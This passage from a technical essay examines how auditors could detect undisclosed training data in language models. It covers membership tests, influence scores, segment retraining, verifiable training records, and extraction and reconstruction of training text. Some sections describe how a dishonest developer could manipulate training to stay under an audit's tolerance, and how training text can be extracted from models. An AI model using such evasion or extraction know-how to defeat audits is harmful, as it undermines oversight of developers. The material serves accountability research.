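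Published hit rates are also low. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, try to distinguish text the model was trained on from text that is just easy to predict. Their score for a token is its loss minus half the model's uncertainty about what comes next, so a low loss counts for more when that uncertainty is high. They average this score over the first appearance of each token in the text. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test caught 22.0% of the training texts in WikiMIA and 14.4% in a similar benchmark built from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, averaged across five open models with 2.7 to 20 billion weights. Plain loss caught 12.2% and 9.3%.

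The new test beat the seven older ones on average, but at a hit rate of 22%, the auditor in the example would flag about 2 documents correctly and 500 wrongly. Both benchmarks also split texts by date, so the real rates may be lower. When Ke and colleagues ran the test on paraphrases of the texts, it still flagged 21.1% and 9.9% of them. The test must therefore respond partly to a text's content or date, not just to the exact words the model saw.

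The large models and large datasets used in commercial training have opposite effects on memorisation. Larger models memorise more, as the table shows, but in *Hubble*, the same number of copies left a weaker trace in a model trained on 500 billion tokens than in one trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues note that Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. A paper that appears once in a corpus of that size would be hard to detect. A paper that appears on dozens of websites would be easier to detect, unless the developer removed the duplicates.

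Checkpoints should help with documents from early in training. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only during the first quarter of a run, the finished model had not memorised them. In checkpoints from that run, memorisation of the most repeated texts rose, peaked once the insertions ended, and then faded, which agrees with Choi and colleagues' finding. In *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks*, More, Ganesh and Farnadi (2025) used a more demanding test, checking whether Pythia would continue a training passage word for word. Combining several checkpoints recovered up to 1.5 times as much text as using one. Reproducing a long, distinctive stretch of a candidate document is much better evidence than a low loss, although the model could have learned the words from a copy or a quotation.

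### Copies and rewritten text

Ke and colleagues call exact membership "a blurred target" because an unused text can overlap heavily with the training data. In *Hubble*, models trained on some of the synthetic biographies assigned higher probability to the unseen biographies than models trained on none. The unseen biographies described different people but shared a template and some general patterns with those used in training. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) examines closer matches by grouping near-copies of news and Wikipedia text into families, then randomising whether the exact target is in the training set while keeping the background data fixed. As the title states, near-copies break tests for the exact record.

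There is some evidence that models can distinguish a text they were trained on from a paraphrase of it. Wei and colleagues took pairs of sentences with the same meaning and inserted one from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. Models began to prefer the inserted version after seeing as few as four copies of it. An auditor who suspects that the textbook chapter was used in training could therefore write several paraphrases and check whether the model prefers the original. But the model may prefer the original because it is better written, so the auditor would also need to check how strongly the model prefers the originals of comparable chapters that were not used in training.

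A developer could also rewrite a document before training on it. In one *Hubble* experiment, the researchers trained models on paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies. Given the rest of a biography, the larger model could still pick the missing detail from a list 89% of the time, compared with 100% with exact copies. A membership test could correctly find that the original biography was not in the training data, even though the model's knowledge came from that biography.

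### Testing a whole collection

Weak evidence about single documents can become strong when it is combined across many. *Beyond Data Privacy* describes research in which pooling the signals from many sentences made it possible to tell reliably whether a dataset was in the training data. Under the bell-curve assumption, an AUC of 0.545 means that the average scores of used and unused texts differ by about 0.16 standard deviations. With 400 documents, the random error in the average is 0.05 standard deviations, about a third of that difference. An auditor therefore has a much better chance of detecting the use of a journal's whole archive than the use of a single paper.

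The calculation assumes that the developer used all 400 documents, that the errors in their scores are independent, and that the comparison set is large and well matched. Pooling does not correct for a biased comparison set. If older papers are easier for the model to predict than newer ones by the same 0.16 standard deviations, the result will look exactly as it would if the documents had been in the training data. The finding would also apply only to the collection as a whole and would not prove that the developer used any particular paper in it.

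### Using both tests

Influence scores and membership tests are worth combining because they fail in different ways. An influence score can pick out a relevant paper that the developer never used, while a membership test can flag a football report that the developer did use but that has nothing to do with the query. A document that passes both tests is a much stronger candidate than one that passes only one.

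Influence scores can also raise the base rate by narrowing the set of documents to test. Suppose they reduce the 10,000 candidates to a shortlist of 100 that contains 5 of the 10 used documents. A membership test with an 80% hit rate and 1% false alarms would then flag 4 used documents and about 1 unused one, so around 80% of the accusations would be correct instead of 7%. The best case for tracing influence in an audit is that the scores can be used to choose which documents to test, while the membership test provides the evidence that the developer used them.

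The calculation is optimistic for two reasons. First, it assumes a higher hit rate than the 1.5% estimated above for a book passage seen once. At 1.5%, only about 7% of the flagged documents would have been in the training data, even on the shortlist. Second, the shortlist will be full of documents that closely resemble the training data, because similar content gives them high scores, and these documents are the most likely to trigger false alarms. The comparison documents should therefore have high influence scores too.

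Timing offers another check. If the model learned the answer from a candidate document, its loss on that document should drop sharply in a training segment where its loss on the query also fell. But an unused paper on the same subject will probably also become easier to predict when the model learns that subject. Such papers would then match more often than the 1% expected if their largest drops were spread randomly across 100 segments. Comparison documents can show how often unused documents match.

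The harm done by a false flag depends on what the auditor does with it. A regulator might fine an honest developer, or force it to withdraw a model, over a paper it never used. If the paper is restricted, suspicion could fall on the few people who had access to it. Developers would also have less reason to hand over checkpoints if doing so exposed them to accusations they couldn't easily disprove. To prove that a document was not among trillions of training tokens, a developer has to convince everyone that the corpus it shows them is the one it trained on.

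An auditor should therefore investigate a flagged document further before concluding that it was undisclosed training data. They can first search the declared corpus for copies, quotations and paraphrases, any of which could explain the result without undisclosed data. If they find none, they can ask the developer for download logs and the records of the segment where the loss fell.

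## Can hidden data be detected without a candidate document?

An auditor without the hidden document can't score it or run a membership test on it, but can still check whether the declared documents account for what the model learned. If the declared data in a segment explain only part of the fall in the query's loss, the rest must come from another source, even if the auditor never identifies it.

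### Adding up the declared contributions

This *shortfall test* relies on Lemma 3.1 of Pruthi and colleagues (all the documents' ideal scores add up to the total fall in loss), which also holds within a single segment. The auditor adds up the declared documents' contributions and subtracts the sum from the fall that occurred:

shortfall = L(q, w_i−1) − L(q, w_i) − Σ η_t ∇L(q, w_t) · g_t, over the steps *t* in segment *i*

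Here w_i−1 and w_i are the checkpoints at the start and end of segment *i*, and g_t is the average gradient of the declared documents in the batch at step *t*. If the developer used AdamW, the auditor has to replace g_t with AdamW's rescaled version. A positive shortfall means the sum is inaccurate or the model also learned from undeclared data.

The auditor can use the summed gradient of the documents in each training step instead of a separate gradient for each document. Suppose three declared documents have the gradients (1, 1), (1, −2) and (0, 1), and the query's gradient is (2, 1). Their dot products with the query's gradient are 3, 0 and 1, which add up to 4. Adding the documents' gradients first gives (2, 0), whose dot product with the query's gradient is also 4. For a Deep Ignorance segment of the size estimated earlier, this replaces about four million products with about 1,200,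 one per training step. The auditor learns nothing about individual documents this way, but the test doesn't require that information.

If the model worked out an answer from permitted text, there should be no shortfall. In the lighthouse example, if the developer declared both the building survey and the architect's biography, the sum includes their contributions as well as the gazetteer's. In principle, the test can therefore distinguish inference from hidden data, which a ranking of documents cannot do.

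The separation can fail when the model learns the pieces at different times. Suppose the developer secretly used the survey in segment 10 and openly used the biography in segment 40. The loss on "212" falls in segment 40, and the biography accounts for the whole fall because the model had already learned the staircase's height. The auditor would find a shortfall only by examining segment 10, perhaps with a query about the staircase. Auditors can therefore benefit from testing the facts behind an answer as well as the answer itself.

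All of this is a derivation rather than an established method. Pruthi and colleagues did not try it on hidden data, and it is unclear whether anyone else has.

### How large does the gap have to be?

Suppose the query's loss falls by 0.30 over a segment and the declared data explain 0.26, leaving a gap of 0.04. Whether that gap suggests hidden data depends on the size of the gaps in honest segments. If those gaps are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, about a fifth of honest segments will have a gap of 0.04 or more. If the standard deviation is 0.01, only about one in 30,000 will, and an auditor who tested 100 honest segments would have about a 0.3% chance of seeing such a gap.

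The gaps may not centre on zero, however. The best evidence for the sum's accuracy is the high correlation that Pruthi and colleagues found on handwritten digits, but the correlation would be just as high if every prediction were 10% too low. On a fall of 0.30, that error alone would produce a gap of 0.03. An auditor can check for this by running the same calculation on control queries, such as questions about football or railway history whose answers are in the declared corpus. If they have similar gaps, the estimate is probably biased. If only the virology queries have a gap, hidden data is a better explanation, and the auditor also learns something about its subject.

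The sum also requires the weights at every step, and the auditor has only the two checkpoints. They could use the gradients at those checkpoints instead, but this approximation is why TracInCP scores don't add up to the change in loss. Or they could recreate the missing steps by training from the first checkpoint on the declared data. They would then no longer need the sum, because they could measure the loss at the end of the rerun.

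### Rerunning a segment

*Segment retraining* means training from one reported checkpoint on the data declared for that segment, then comparing the resulting weights with the next reported checkpoint. It works because the final weights are the "nearly-deterministic result" of the training settings and the sequence of data (Shavit, 2023, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*).

If ŵ_i is the weights at the end of the rerun, the shortfall becomes

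shortfall = L(q, ŵ_i) − L(q, w_i)

In the example, the query's loss falls from 3.70 to 3.40 in the developer's run. The rerun on the declared data reaches only 3.44, so the shortfall is again 0.04. This version makes no first-order approximation and uses the developer's actual optimiser. The auditor can do several reruns to see how much the result varies. If the losses are 3.43, 3.44 and 3.45, the gap looks real because every rerun ends above 3.40 and the results differ by at most 0.02.

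Choi and colleagues use segment retraining without a query. They define *Proof-of-Training-Data* as a protocol by which a developer can convince an auditor that a particular dataset produced a particular set of weights. With high probability, a valid protocol must accept an honest developer's records and reject false ones, even if a dishonest developer uses more computation on the deception than on the original training. They describe their methods as a toolkit of heuristics and do not claim to meet this standard.

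They measure the mismatch in weights as

retraining error = ‖ŵ_i − w_i‖ / ½(‖ŵ_i − w_i−1‖ + ‖w_i − w_i−1‖)

where the double bars mean distance in weight space. Suppose the reported checkpoint is 5.0 units from the start of the segment, the rerun ends 4.8 units from it, and the two endpoints are 0.49 units apart. The error is 0.49/4.9, or 0.10. If repeated reruns of the declared data typically differ by 0.02, the developer's run almost certainly included something else.

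A difference in weights is evidence that the records are incomplete, but the missing data might be harmless. A shortfall in the query's loss connects the missing data to the hazardous answer.

### The data-addition experiment

Choi and colleagues tested whether an auditor could notice undeclared text. They used the same GPT-2 set-up as for the memorisation test, with 18 segments of about 490 million tokens each. They added undeclared text to the first, tenth or last segment. This was either more web text from the same source, equal to 50% of the segment's declared text (about 245 million tokens), or code from GitHub, equal to 5% (about 25 million tokens). They repeated the experiment with four random seeds.

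The memorisation test, which checks for a jump in how well the model predicts a segment's documents, found nothing unusual. It examines the declared documents, and the developer in this scenario did train on them.

Two other measurements did reveal the additions. The distance between consecutive checkpoints spiked visibly at the altered segment because the extra text moved the weights further than usual. An auditor can calculate this distance from the checkpoints alone. Retraining the suspicious segment on the declared data then produced weights that differed from the reported ones more than repeated honest runs differed from each other. Both signals appeared even with the 5% of code. In a follow-up with the 70-million-weight Pythia model, retraining also detected an addition of about 3% (1/32) of similar text.

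If undeclared text *replaced* some of the declared text, the distance between checkpoints might look normal, but the memorisation test could detect that some declared documents were missing. When Choi and colleagues removed 5% of a segment's data from GPT-2's training, a version of the test could detect the removal from a sample of 1% of the data. The test gave a looser bound on the missing data in the smallest Pythia model, so it may need models above a certain size.

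### Would it catch a few hundred papers?

Choi and colleagues say that their defences would miss a modest amount of data added to a small number of segments. A hidden set of hazardous documents could easily be that small. The specialist papers in the Deep Ignorance fine-tuning experiment averaged roughly 12,000 tokens each, so 300 of them contain about 3.7 million tokens. The table compares 300 such papers, and the full collection, with the additions in the experiments, assuming that a Deep Ignorance segment covers 5 billion tokens.

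| Undeclared text added to one segment | Size relative to declared text | Did retraining detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Similar web text, GPT-2 | 50% | Yes |
| GitHub code, GPT-2 | 5% | Yes |
| Similar text, Pythia-70M | 3% | Yes |
| 24,453 specialist papers, Deep Ignorance | 6% | Not tested |
| 300 specialist papers, Deep Ignorance | 0.07% | Not tested |

The full collection of papers is within the range of the successful tests if the developer used it all in one segment. The set of 300 is about 40 times smaller than the smallest addition detected in these experiments. Spreading the full collection evenly over 100 segments would reduce it to 0.06% of each. Any segment the auditor picked would then contain some undeclared text, but very little to detect.

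When the text is in only one or two segments, the auditor also has to pick the right ones. If one segment out of 100 was altered, rerunning five at random has a 5% chance of including it. An auditor investigating a hazardous answer can start with the segments where the query's loss fell, which is an advantage over the general-purpose auditor that Choi and colleagues had in mind.

The query may also help detect a small set of hidden papers. The distance between two sets of weights combines differences in every direction, and a few hundred papers add little to the total. But papers that teach the model the answer push the weights in a direction that lowers the query's loss, and there is no particular reason to expect hardware noise to do the same. The shortfall in the query's loss could therefore be clear even when the difference in weights is not, which is a reason to measure both. This argument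 rests on geometry rather than an experiment, and real noise may not be spread evenly across directions.

### Noise from the hardware

The more closely an honest rerun matches the original, the smaller the additions an auditor can detect. Computers round each result, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Different types of GPU divide up large sums differently, and the small differences grow over many training steps. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) found that models trained on different GPU types drifted apart even with the same data order, random seed and software. The drift was significantly smaller than the effect of changing the data order, which is somewhat reassuring for an auditor looking for large discrepancies.

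Srivastava and colleagues also found a way to remove the drift. The developer computes at higher precision than the model needs, rounds the results after each layer, and records which way it rounded. The auditor copies those choices where the two machines would otherwise round differently. With this method, they got identical weights on three types of GPU, both when training a 23-million-weight image classifier from scratch and when fine-tuning GPT-2.

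If honest reruns are identical, the auditor can treat any difference as a discrepancy. The auditor could then detect a single undeclared paper by rerunning the segment of training that included it. But the developer has to set up training for exact reruns from the start and keep the rounding records. Developers train large models across many machines, and Srivastava and colleagues leave that case to future work.

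The alternative is to measure the noise and allow for it. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does this for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model. It reruns the declared training on ten types of GPU, records how much the results differ, and sets the rejection threshold at three times those differences. It compares the gradients at the reported and rerun endpoints instead of the weights, and it uses the whole distribution of differences because a single distance can hide a change confined to a few weights. In tests, it rejected at most 1.1% of honest segments.

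Methods that compare weights became less reliable as segments got longer. Su and colleagues simulated a provider who manipulates training to change particular predictions while staying within the auditor's tolerance. On Qwen3-4B, a check based on the distance between weights stopped every attempt when the auditor compared the weights after every step. When the comparisons were 100 steps apart, it missed 13% of attempts, and at 2,000 steps it missed all of them. The gradient comparison missed none at any segment length. A Deep Ignorance segment is about 1,200 steps, which is long enough for this to be a concern.

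These results are encouraging for an auditor but do not show whether the gradient comparison would find a few hidden papers. The experiments covered fine-tuning, mostly of a small part of each model, and simulated other kinds of cheating, such as skipping data or altering the declared inputs. Su and colleagues also warn that a threshold measured in one setting may not hold after a large change to the model, training method or hardware.

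### Recording the run as it happens

A developer could instead produce the evidence during training. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) present software that records a compact fingerprint of the weights, the optimiser's state and the data at every step. It links the records so that altering one later breaks the chain. It also reruns a random 1% of the steps, chosen only after the developer has committed to the results. An auditor can check the finished record without repeating the training.

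Liu and Sharma trained models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. They report near-certain detection of added, removed and substituted data at amounts large enough for meaningful *poisoning* (planting data to change a model's behaviour). They also compared their system with Choi and colleagues' memorisation test and found, as Choi and colleagues had, that the memorisation test does not reliably detect added data.

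Detection is again nearly certain only if the undeclared data affect enough of the run. If the software checks 1% of steps and always recognises an altered one, the chance of catching at least one of *k* altered steps is 1 − 0.99^k. That is over 99% for 500 altered steps, 63% for 100, and about 10% for ten. A higher checking rate improves the odds but requires repeating more of the training.

### Are the checkpoints genuine?

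All these tests, except those that use records made during training, compare one part of the developer's account with another. A false declaration could pass if it came with false checkpoints that matched it. *Proof-of-Training-Data* therefore requires evidence that the reported run produced the released model.

Checking the end of the run is simple, because the last checkpoint must match the released weights. If the developer fine-tuned the model afterwards, the records must cover that too. Checking the beginning is harder. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a developer who trains on a private dataset first and then on the declared one. Every declared segment could be reproducible even though the first one started from weights already trained on the private data.

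Choi and colleagues deal with this by making the starting weights and the data order depend on the dataset. The developer computes a *hash* of each document, a short code that changes unpredictably if anyone alters the text. The developer then hashes all these codes together with a random number to get the seed that generates the starting weights and the data order. An auditor with the declared corpus can recompute the seed and check the weights and order against it.

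Changing one character in one document would produce a completely different order, so a developer can't easily find another dataset that fits the same checkpoints. The memorisation test can show whether the model was trained on the declared documents in the declared order. If the order were unrelated, the chance that at least 70 out of 100 documents from a segment would show a larger jump than the median training document is about 0.004%.

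A developer could follow a committed order exactly and still mix in other text, so the auditor still needs segment retraining to detect additions. The scheme also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its own outputs, because nobody knows those outputs in advance.

If the developer has already trained the model without such a commitment, the auditor has to rely on signs of forgery. Choi and colleagues look for sudden jumps in the weights and for checkpoints that show no memory of recent training data. *SciCheck* (2026) also looks for copied records by comparing each saved state with the one from exactly one pass through the data earlier, since honest training never repeats itself. This check is less useful for language models trained on most of their data only once. Passing these checks does not prove that the records are genuine. Liu and Sharma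 offer a mathematical guarantee, but it assumes that the developer cannot forge or modify the recording software, which runs on the developer's own machines.

A passed test does little to support a developer's claim of innocence if the checkpoints might be forged. But when a rerun clearly fails to reproduce a segment, something in the developer's account is wrong, whether it is the data, the settings or the checkpoints. This could still be an honest mistake. For example, engineers might have restarted the run after a crash and skipped some batches without recording it. The auditor should let the developer correct the log, then rerun the segment with the corrected version.

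## Where would the candidate documents come from?

A failed rerun can show that the developer used undeclared text, but it doesn't reveal the text itself. Influence scores don't either, because they only rank documents the auditor already has, so the auditor has to find the undeclared document, or something close to it, by other means.

### Why the text can't be computed from the weights

In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Vardi and colleagues (2022) recovered many training *images* using only the weights of small networks trained on at most 1,000 images. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks*, Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023) found preliminary evidence that this can work with 5,000. These methods start from a guess, measure how badly it fits the network, and use the gradient to make each pixel slightly lighter or darker. After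 many small adjustments, the guess can turn into a real training image.

Tokens can't be adjusted slightly, because each is an entry in a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in GPT-2) with nothing halfway between "virus" and "vaccine". The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its *embedding*, and a gradient can't pass back through the lookup to identify a better token. An auditor could adjust the embeddings instead, but the results usually match no token, and replacing each with the nearest real one may produce nonsense. According to *TIGER* (2026), attacks that rely on such adjustments often scale poorly to large language models and large batches. Trying every combination is also infeasible, since there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token passages.

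For very small amounts of text, *DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by testing tokens one at a time instead of adjusting them. The gradient in the model's first attention layer is built from the embeddings of the tokens in the batch. If the batch has fewer tokens than an embedding has numbers, those embeddings span only part of the available space, and the embedding of a token from outside the batch will almost certainly fall outside that part. The method keeps the tokens whose embeddings fall inside it, then uses a similar check on the second layer to put them in order. With 32 sentences and GPT-2, the first check cut the possible opening tokens from about 50,000 to fewer than 300, and the second left only the correct 32.

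Exact recovery is impossible when there are more tokens than numbers in an embedding. That limit is 4,096 tokens for Llama 2-7B, which is about the size of the Deep Ignorance models. One annealing step in Deep Ignorance used about a thousand times that many, and the auditor sees only the combined effect of a whole segment. Even if a rerun isolated the effect of the hidden text perfectly, a single 12,000-token paper would be about three times the limit. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) recovered meaningful text from as many as 128 film reviews mixed together, but those contained at most about 65,000 tokens, and a segment contains 5 billion. For pretraining data, the auditor will therefore have to search for the document rather than reconstruct it.

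### Places to search

The documents the developer's own filter rejected are an obvious place to start. The developer already had them, and a simple mistake, such as loading the unfiltered copy of a file, would put them back into training. If the developer used only a few of them, the rest would also make good comparison documents, because they cover the same subjects as the suspected source and come from the same period. But there may be a lot of them. Deep Ignorance's filter rejected roughly 34 million pretraining documents, if the earlier estimate of segment size is right.

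A dishonest developer could also remove incriminating papers before handing over the candidate documents. The auditor would be safer getting the original datasets and rerunning the filter. This still misses anything that never went through the filter, such as a collection of papers that the developer bought and added late in training.

Public web archives such as Common Crawl hold much of what a developer could have scraped, and an auditor could use the list of domains in the EU summary to decide which sites to try first. Archives tend to miss paywalled journals, most books, private forums and sites that block crawlers. They are also so large that a membership test would wrongly flag many pages, and calculating gradients for every page would take too much compute. The auditor would therefore need to narrow the pool with a word search first.

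Specialist collections, such as the 24,453 papers that experts selected for *Deep Ignorance*, are much smaller and contain a higher proportion of plausible sources. They reflect what experts read, which is mostly journal papers, so lecture notes or a thesis in another language could easily be missing, even if they contain the same facts.

Some material won't be in any of these places. It might be an unpublished laboratory report, answers the developer paid specialists to write, or text another model generated for training. Searching harder won't find it, so the lack of a match is only weak evidence that the developer is innocent.

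### Text drawn out of the model

The model itself is another possible source of leads. As *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) explains, language models memorise some of their training text and can sometimes reproduce it. The usual test gives the model 50 tokens from a training document and checks whether it continues with the next 50.

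That test requires the document. More and colleagues took every prompt from the true training text, so their results show how to confirm a candidate rather than how to find one. Guessing the opening of a missing paper probably wouldn't work, because masking or deleting even a few random tokens from the prompt made extraction much less successful. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs no access to the weights. It checks whether a model can fill in the least predictable words of a passage, so it also requires the text.

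To get new leads, the auditor has to use prompts that don't depend on the missing document, such as the hazardous question itself or the standard opening of a methods section. This may work better for fine-tuning data than for pretraining data. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) extracted significant amounts of data from the later training phases of open models. They looked for matches in meaning because comparing exact wording misses many near-copies. A base model they trained on the extracted text recovered a meaningful part of the original model's performance.

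The model might have made up a passage or pieced it together from declared documents, so the auditor should treat the passage as a lead and search libraries for its distinctive phrases. If the search finds a real paper containing the same long passage, that is strong evidence that the model trained on the paper, because the auditor didn't have the paper when the model produced the words. The remaining innocent explanation is that a declared document quotes the passage, which the auditor can check.

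### Searching by the direction the weights moved

An auditor with a large pool of documents and no leads could ask which of them would have moved the weights the way training did. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, do this with a method called SELECT. They start with a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, and they have none of the fine-tuning data. If w_0 is the base weights and w_f the fine-tuned weights, SELECT looks for a set of documents with the largest total of

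match(d) = −∇L(d, w_0) · (w_f − w_0)

The minus sign is there because training moves the weights against the gradient. (The paper's formula leaves it out.) Where TracInCP uses a query, this score uses the change in the weights.

SELECT builds its set one document at a time, because the highest-scoring documents tend to be near-copies of one another and so work badly as a set. It keeps a running sum of the chosen documents' gradients and, at each step, adds the document that brings the sum closest to the direction of the weight change.

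Suppose the weights moved in the direction (1, 1), and three documents would push them by (4, 1), (4, 0.9) and (0, 3). Their scores are 5, 4.9 and 3. Choosing the top two gives a total push of (8, 1.9), mostly along the first weight. The greedy method also starts with (4, 1) but then adds (0, 3), because the total, (4, 4), is in the same direction as (1, 1). This example compares directions, as Morris and colleagues describe in words. Their printed formula only adds up separate scores, so taken literally it would always choose the top scorers.

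Some shortcuts make the search practical. SELECT uses only the gradient of the model's last layer and compresses it to 4,096 numbers. It replaces missing checkpoints with points on a straight line between the two sets of weights. In the classification tests, the fine-tuned model also supplies the labels for the candidate texts.

For these tests, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights, on 10,000 examples per task. They then used SELECT to choose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages and trained a new model on them. The table shows the new model's accuracy.

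| Task | Random passages | Highest individual scores | SELECT | True data (10,000 examples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 news topics) | 65.6% | 48.0% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia (14 types of article) | 40.2% | 20.5% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB (positive or negative film reviews) | 55.2% | 53.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

SELECT beat random choice on all three tasks but came close to the true data only on AG News. Another test used Llama 3.2 and MSMARCO, a collection of web passages. It measured *perplexity*, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. With 3 billion weights, perplexity was 3.3 for random documents, 2.3 for SELECT's and 2.0 for the true data. With 1 billion weights, SELECT reached 2.61, but picking the documents with the lowest perplexity did almost as well, at 2.63, without using gradients. The paper is inconsistent about whether MSMARCO supplied the training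 data or the candidates in this test.

### The right kind of text, the wrong documents

A model trained on 1,000 Wikipedia passages, none of which came from AG News, sorted news stories fairly well. This is encouraging for an auditor who wants to know what sort of material the developer used, but not for one who wants to identify the exact documents, because SELECT would have listed 1,000 documents that the developer never used.

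The texts SELECT chose weren't very similar to the real training data. Morris and colleagues measured the distance in meaning between the two, which on AG News was 1.07, compared with 1.11 for random passages. In a separate check, the distance fell to about 0.69 when they swapped in real training examples. SELECT therefore closed nearly two thirds of the gap in accuracy but only about a tenth of the gap in distance.

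Many different sets of documents produce nearly the same total update to the weights. *LESSER* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared selecting examples by the output layer's gradients with selecting them by the whole model's gradients. The two methods ranked individual examples differently, but the batches they selected had similar total gradients. The document an auditor named as the top match would therefore depend partly on which gradients they used.

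An auditor may not even be able to tell what kind of text the developer used. When Morris and colleagues tried seven candidate pools for the AG News model, real AG News stories gave the best result, at 81.8%. Wikipedia passages were close behind at 79.2%, while a collection of newsgroup posts reached 69.9%. An auditor without the AG News pool would have guessed that the developer used an encyclopedia. The search seems better at identifying the subjects the training data covered than at distinguishing news stories, reference works and forum posts.

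Having the true documents in the pool helps. When Morris and colleagues raised the share of true documents from 10% to about 90%, the selected set became more useful and more similar to the training data. However, any method would pick more true documents from a pool mostly made of them, and the usefulness and similarity measures don't show how many of the selected documents were true.

Pretraining would be much harder. The classification examples had at most 64 tokens each, so a whole fine-tuning set came to at most 640,000 tokens. In a 5-billion-token segment, 300 hidden papers are 0.07% of the text, and the weight change would mostly match ordinary web pages. An auditor who has rerun the segment could search along a different direction, from the rerun's final weights ŵ_i to the reported ones w_i:

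match(d) = −∇L(d, ŵ_i) · (w_i − ŵ_i)

Candidate documents could be inferred from the part of the change between checkpoints that the declared data doesn't explain. That part also contains any hardware noise, and there is no published test of this idea on hidden documents.

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a later method, estimates the mixture of categories in the fine-tuning set without trying to find the documents. It measures how strongly sample texts from each category would push the weights in the direction they moved during fine-tuning, then converts the results into shares of the set. In tests on models fine-tuned on 5,000 examples in known proportions, points on a straight line between the original and fine-tuned weights gave an average error per category of 4.6 percentage points for BERT, an older language model, and 10.4 for a small GPT-2. Assuming equal shares gave an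 error of 15.4. Surprisingly, real checkpoints gave larger errors than the straight-line points, 7.4 for BERT and 12.1 for GPT-2, perhaps because the real path is noisier.

*WARP* is seriously limited for an audit because someone has to list the categories in advance and the estimated shares always add up to 100%. If virology papers aren't on the list, their share goes to other categories. The auditor would have to list the suspected material as a category and compare its estimated share with the estimates for models known not to have trained on it.

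### What a partial match shows

An auditor will often find a document related to the source rather than the source itself. The conclusions they can draw depend on how the two documents differ, and asking the model a few more questions can narrow them down.

The best candidate might be an English translation of a Russian review article. The two share facts but almost no wording, so the translation could have a high influence score and still fail a membership test. The auditor can then say that the model probably learned this content, but not from which version. If the model also answers questions about this content better in Russian than in English, and doesn't do so for comparable facts, the source was probably in Russian.

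If the declared training data includes only a summary of a paper, the auditor should ask the model about details that appear only in the full paper. A model that answers several of these questions correctly must have learned from something fuller than the summary. The summary may account for all the model's answers if they contain nothing beyond it.

Differences between editions can help show which one a model learned from. Suppose the second edition of the Vell guide corrects the number of steps from 212 to 214. If an auditor has only the second edition and the model answers 212, the auditor can conclude that the model learned from the first edition or from something that copied it. Misprints and outdated values are among the best clues because few documents share them and nobody can work them out from general knowledge.

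The auditor cannot conclude from any of these matches that the developer trained on the candidate. The matches can support a finding such as "the model learned specialist virology that the declared corpus does not contain" if a search of the declared corpus finds no source and a rerun shows a shortfall. Such a finding would also justify asking the developer for its licences and download records from the relevant publisher.

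### Holding the hazardous text

A collection of the papers most likely to teach a model dangerous biology would also help a person learn it. O'Brien and colleagues left the documents they removed unlabelled for this reason, and an auditor who gathers such papers in one place undoes that precaution. At a minimum, the auditor should keep the collection and any text extracted from the model on machines without a network connection, limit access to a few vetted users, record who opens what, and set a date for deletion.

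The experts who hold a collection should compute the gradients and scores themselves, and send the auditor only the scores. Petrov and colleagues recovered a 512-token passage perfectly from its gradient on GPT-2, so an uncompressed gradient can be as sensitive as the text.

The results can also be hazardous. A ranking by influence on a dangerous answer shows which papers teach it best, and SELECT is designed to find documents that can train another model to do the same thing. The public version of the audit can give the subject, type of source and strength of the evidence but omit the titles.

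## What would such an audit cost, and what access would it need?

The compute needed to score candidate documents depends mainly on how much text they contain and how many checkpoints the auditor uses. Scoring a well-chosen pool takes little compute, even on a large model, but scoring a whole pretraining corpus at one checkpoint takes as much as training on it did.

### Computing the scores

Training a model with *N* weights takes about 6*N* arithmetic operations per token, 2*N* to predict the token and 4*N* to compute the gradient. A run on *D* tokens therefore takes about 6*ND*. To score a candidate, the auditor does the same calculation at each checkpoint but doesn't update the weights. With *C* candidate tokens and *k* checkpoints, that takes 6*NCk* operations, so

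cost of scoring / cost of training = kC / D

The query is so short that its own gradients add almost nothing.

The table applies this to a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens. It assumes that an H100, a common Nvidia GPU, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second (about 40% of its maximum) and costs $2.50 an hour, as Xiao and Aranguri do in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026).

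| Text to score | Checkpoints | Share of the training run | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 specialist papers (3.7 million tokens) | 10 | 0.00025% | 11 | $27 |
| 24,453 specialist papers (300 million tokens) | 10 | 0.02% | 875 | $2,200 |
| 1 billion tokens | 10 | 0.07% | 2,900 | $7,300 |
| The whole corpus | 1 | 100% | 4.4 million | $11 million |
| The whole corpus | 10 | 1,000% | 44 million | $109 million |

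Comparison documents count towards *C*, and an auditor who wants small *p*-values may need more comparison documents than candidates. The memorisation test needs only the loss, which takes a third as much computation per token as a gradient. But an auditor who doesn't know which segment to examine has to run the test at every checkpoint, which costs about $24,000 for a billion tokens and 100 checkpoints. Rerunning one of 100 equal segments would probably be the largest item in the budget, at about $110,000.

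The last two rows matter if the auditor wants to search the declared corpus for documents the filter missed. Nobody is likely to pay for ten training runs to do that. A word search could first cut the corpus to about a billion tokens, but it might miss sources worded differently from the query.

### Storing the gradients

At 2 bytes per weight, one document's gradient takes up 140 GB. Gradients for a million documents at ten checkpoints would fill 1.4 million terabytes.

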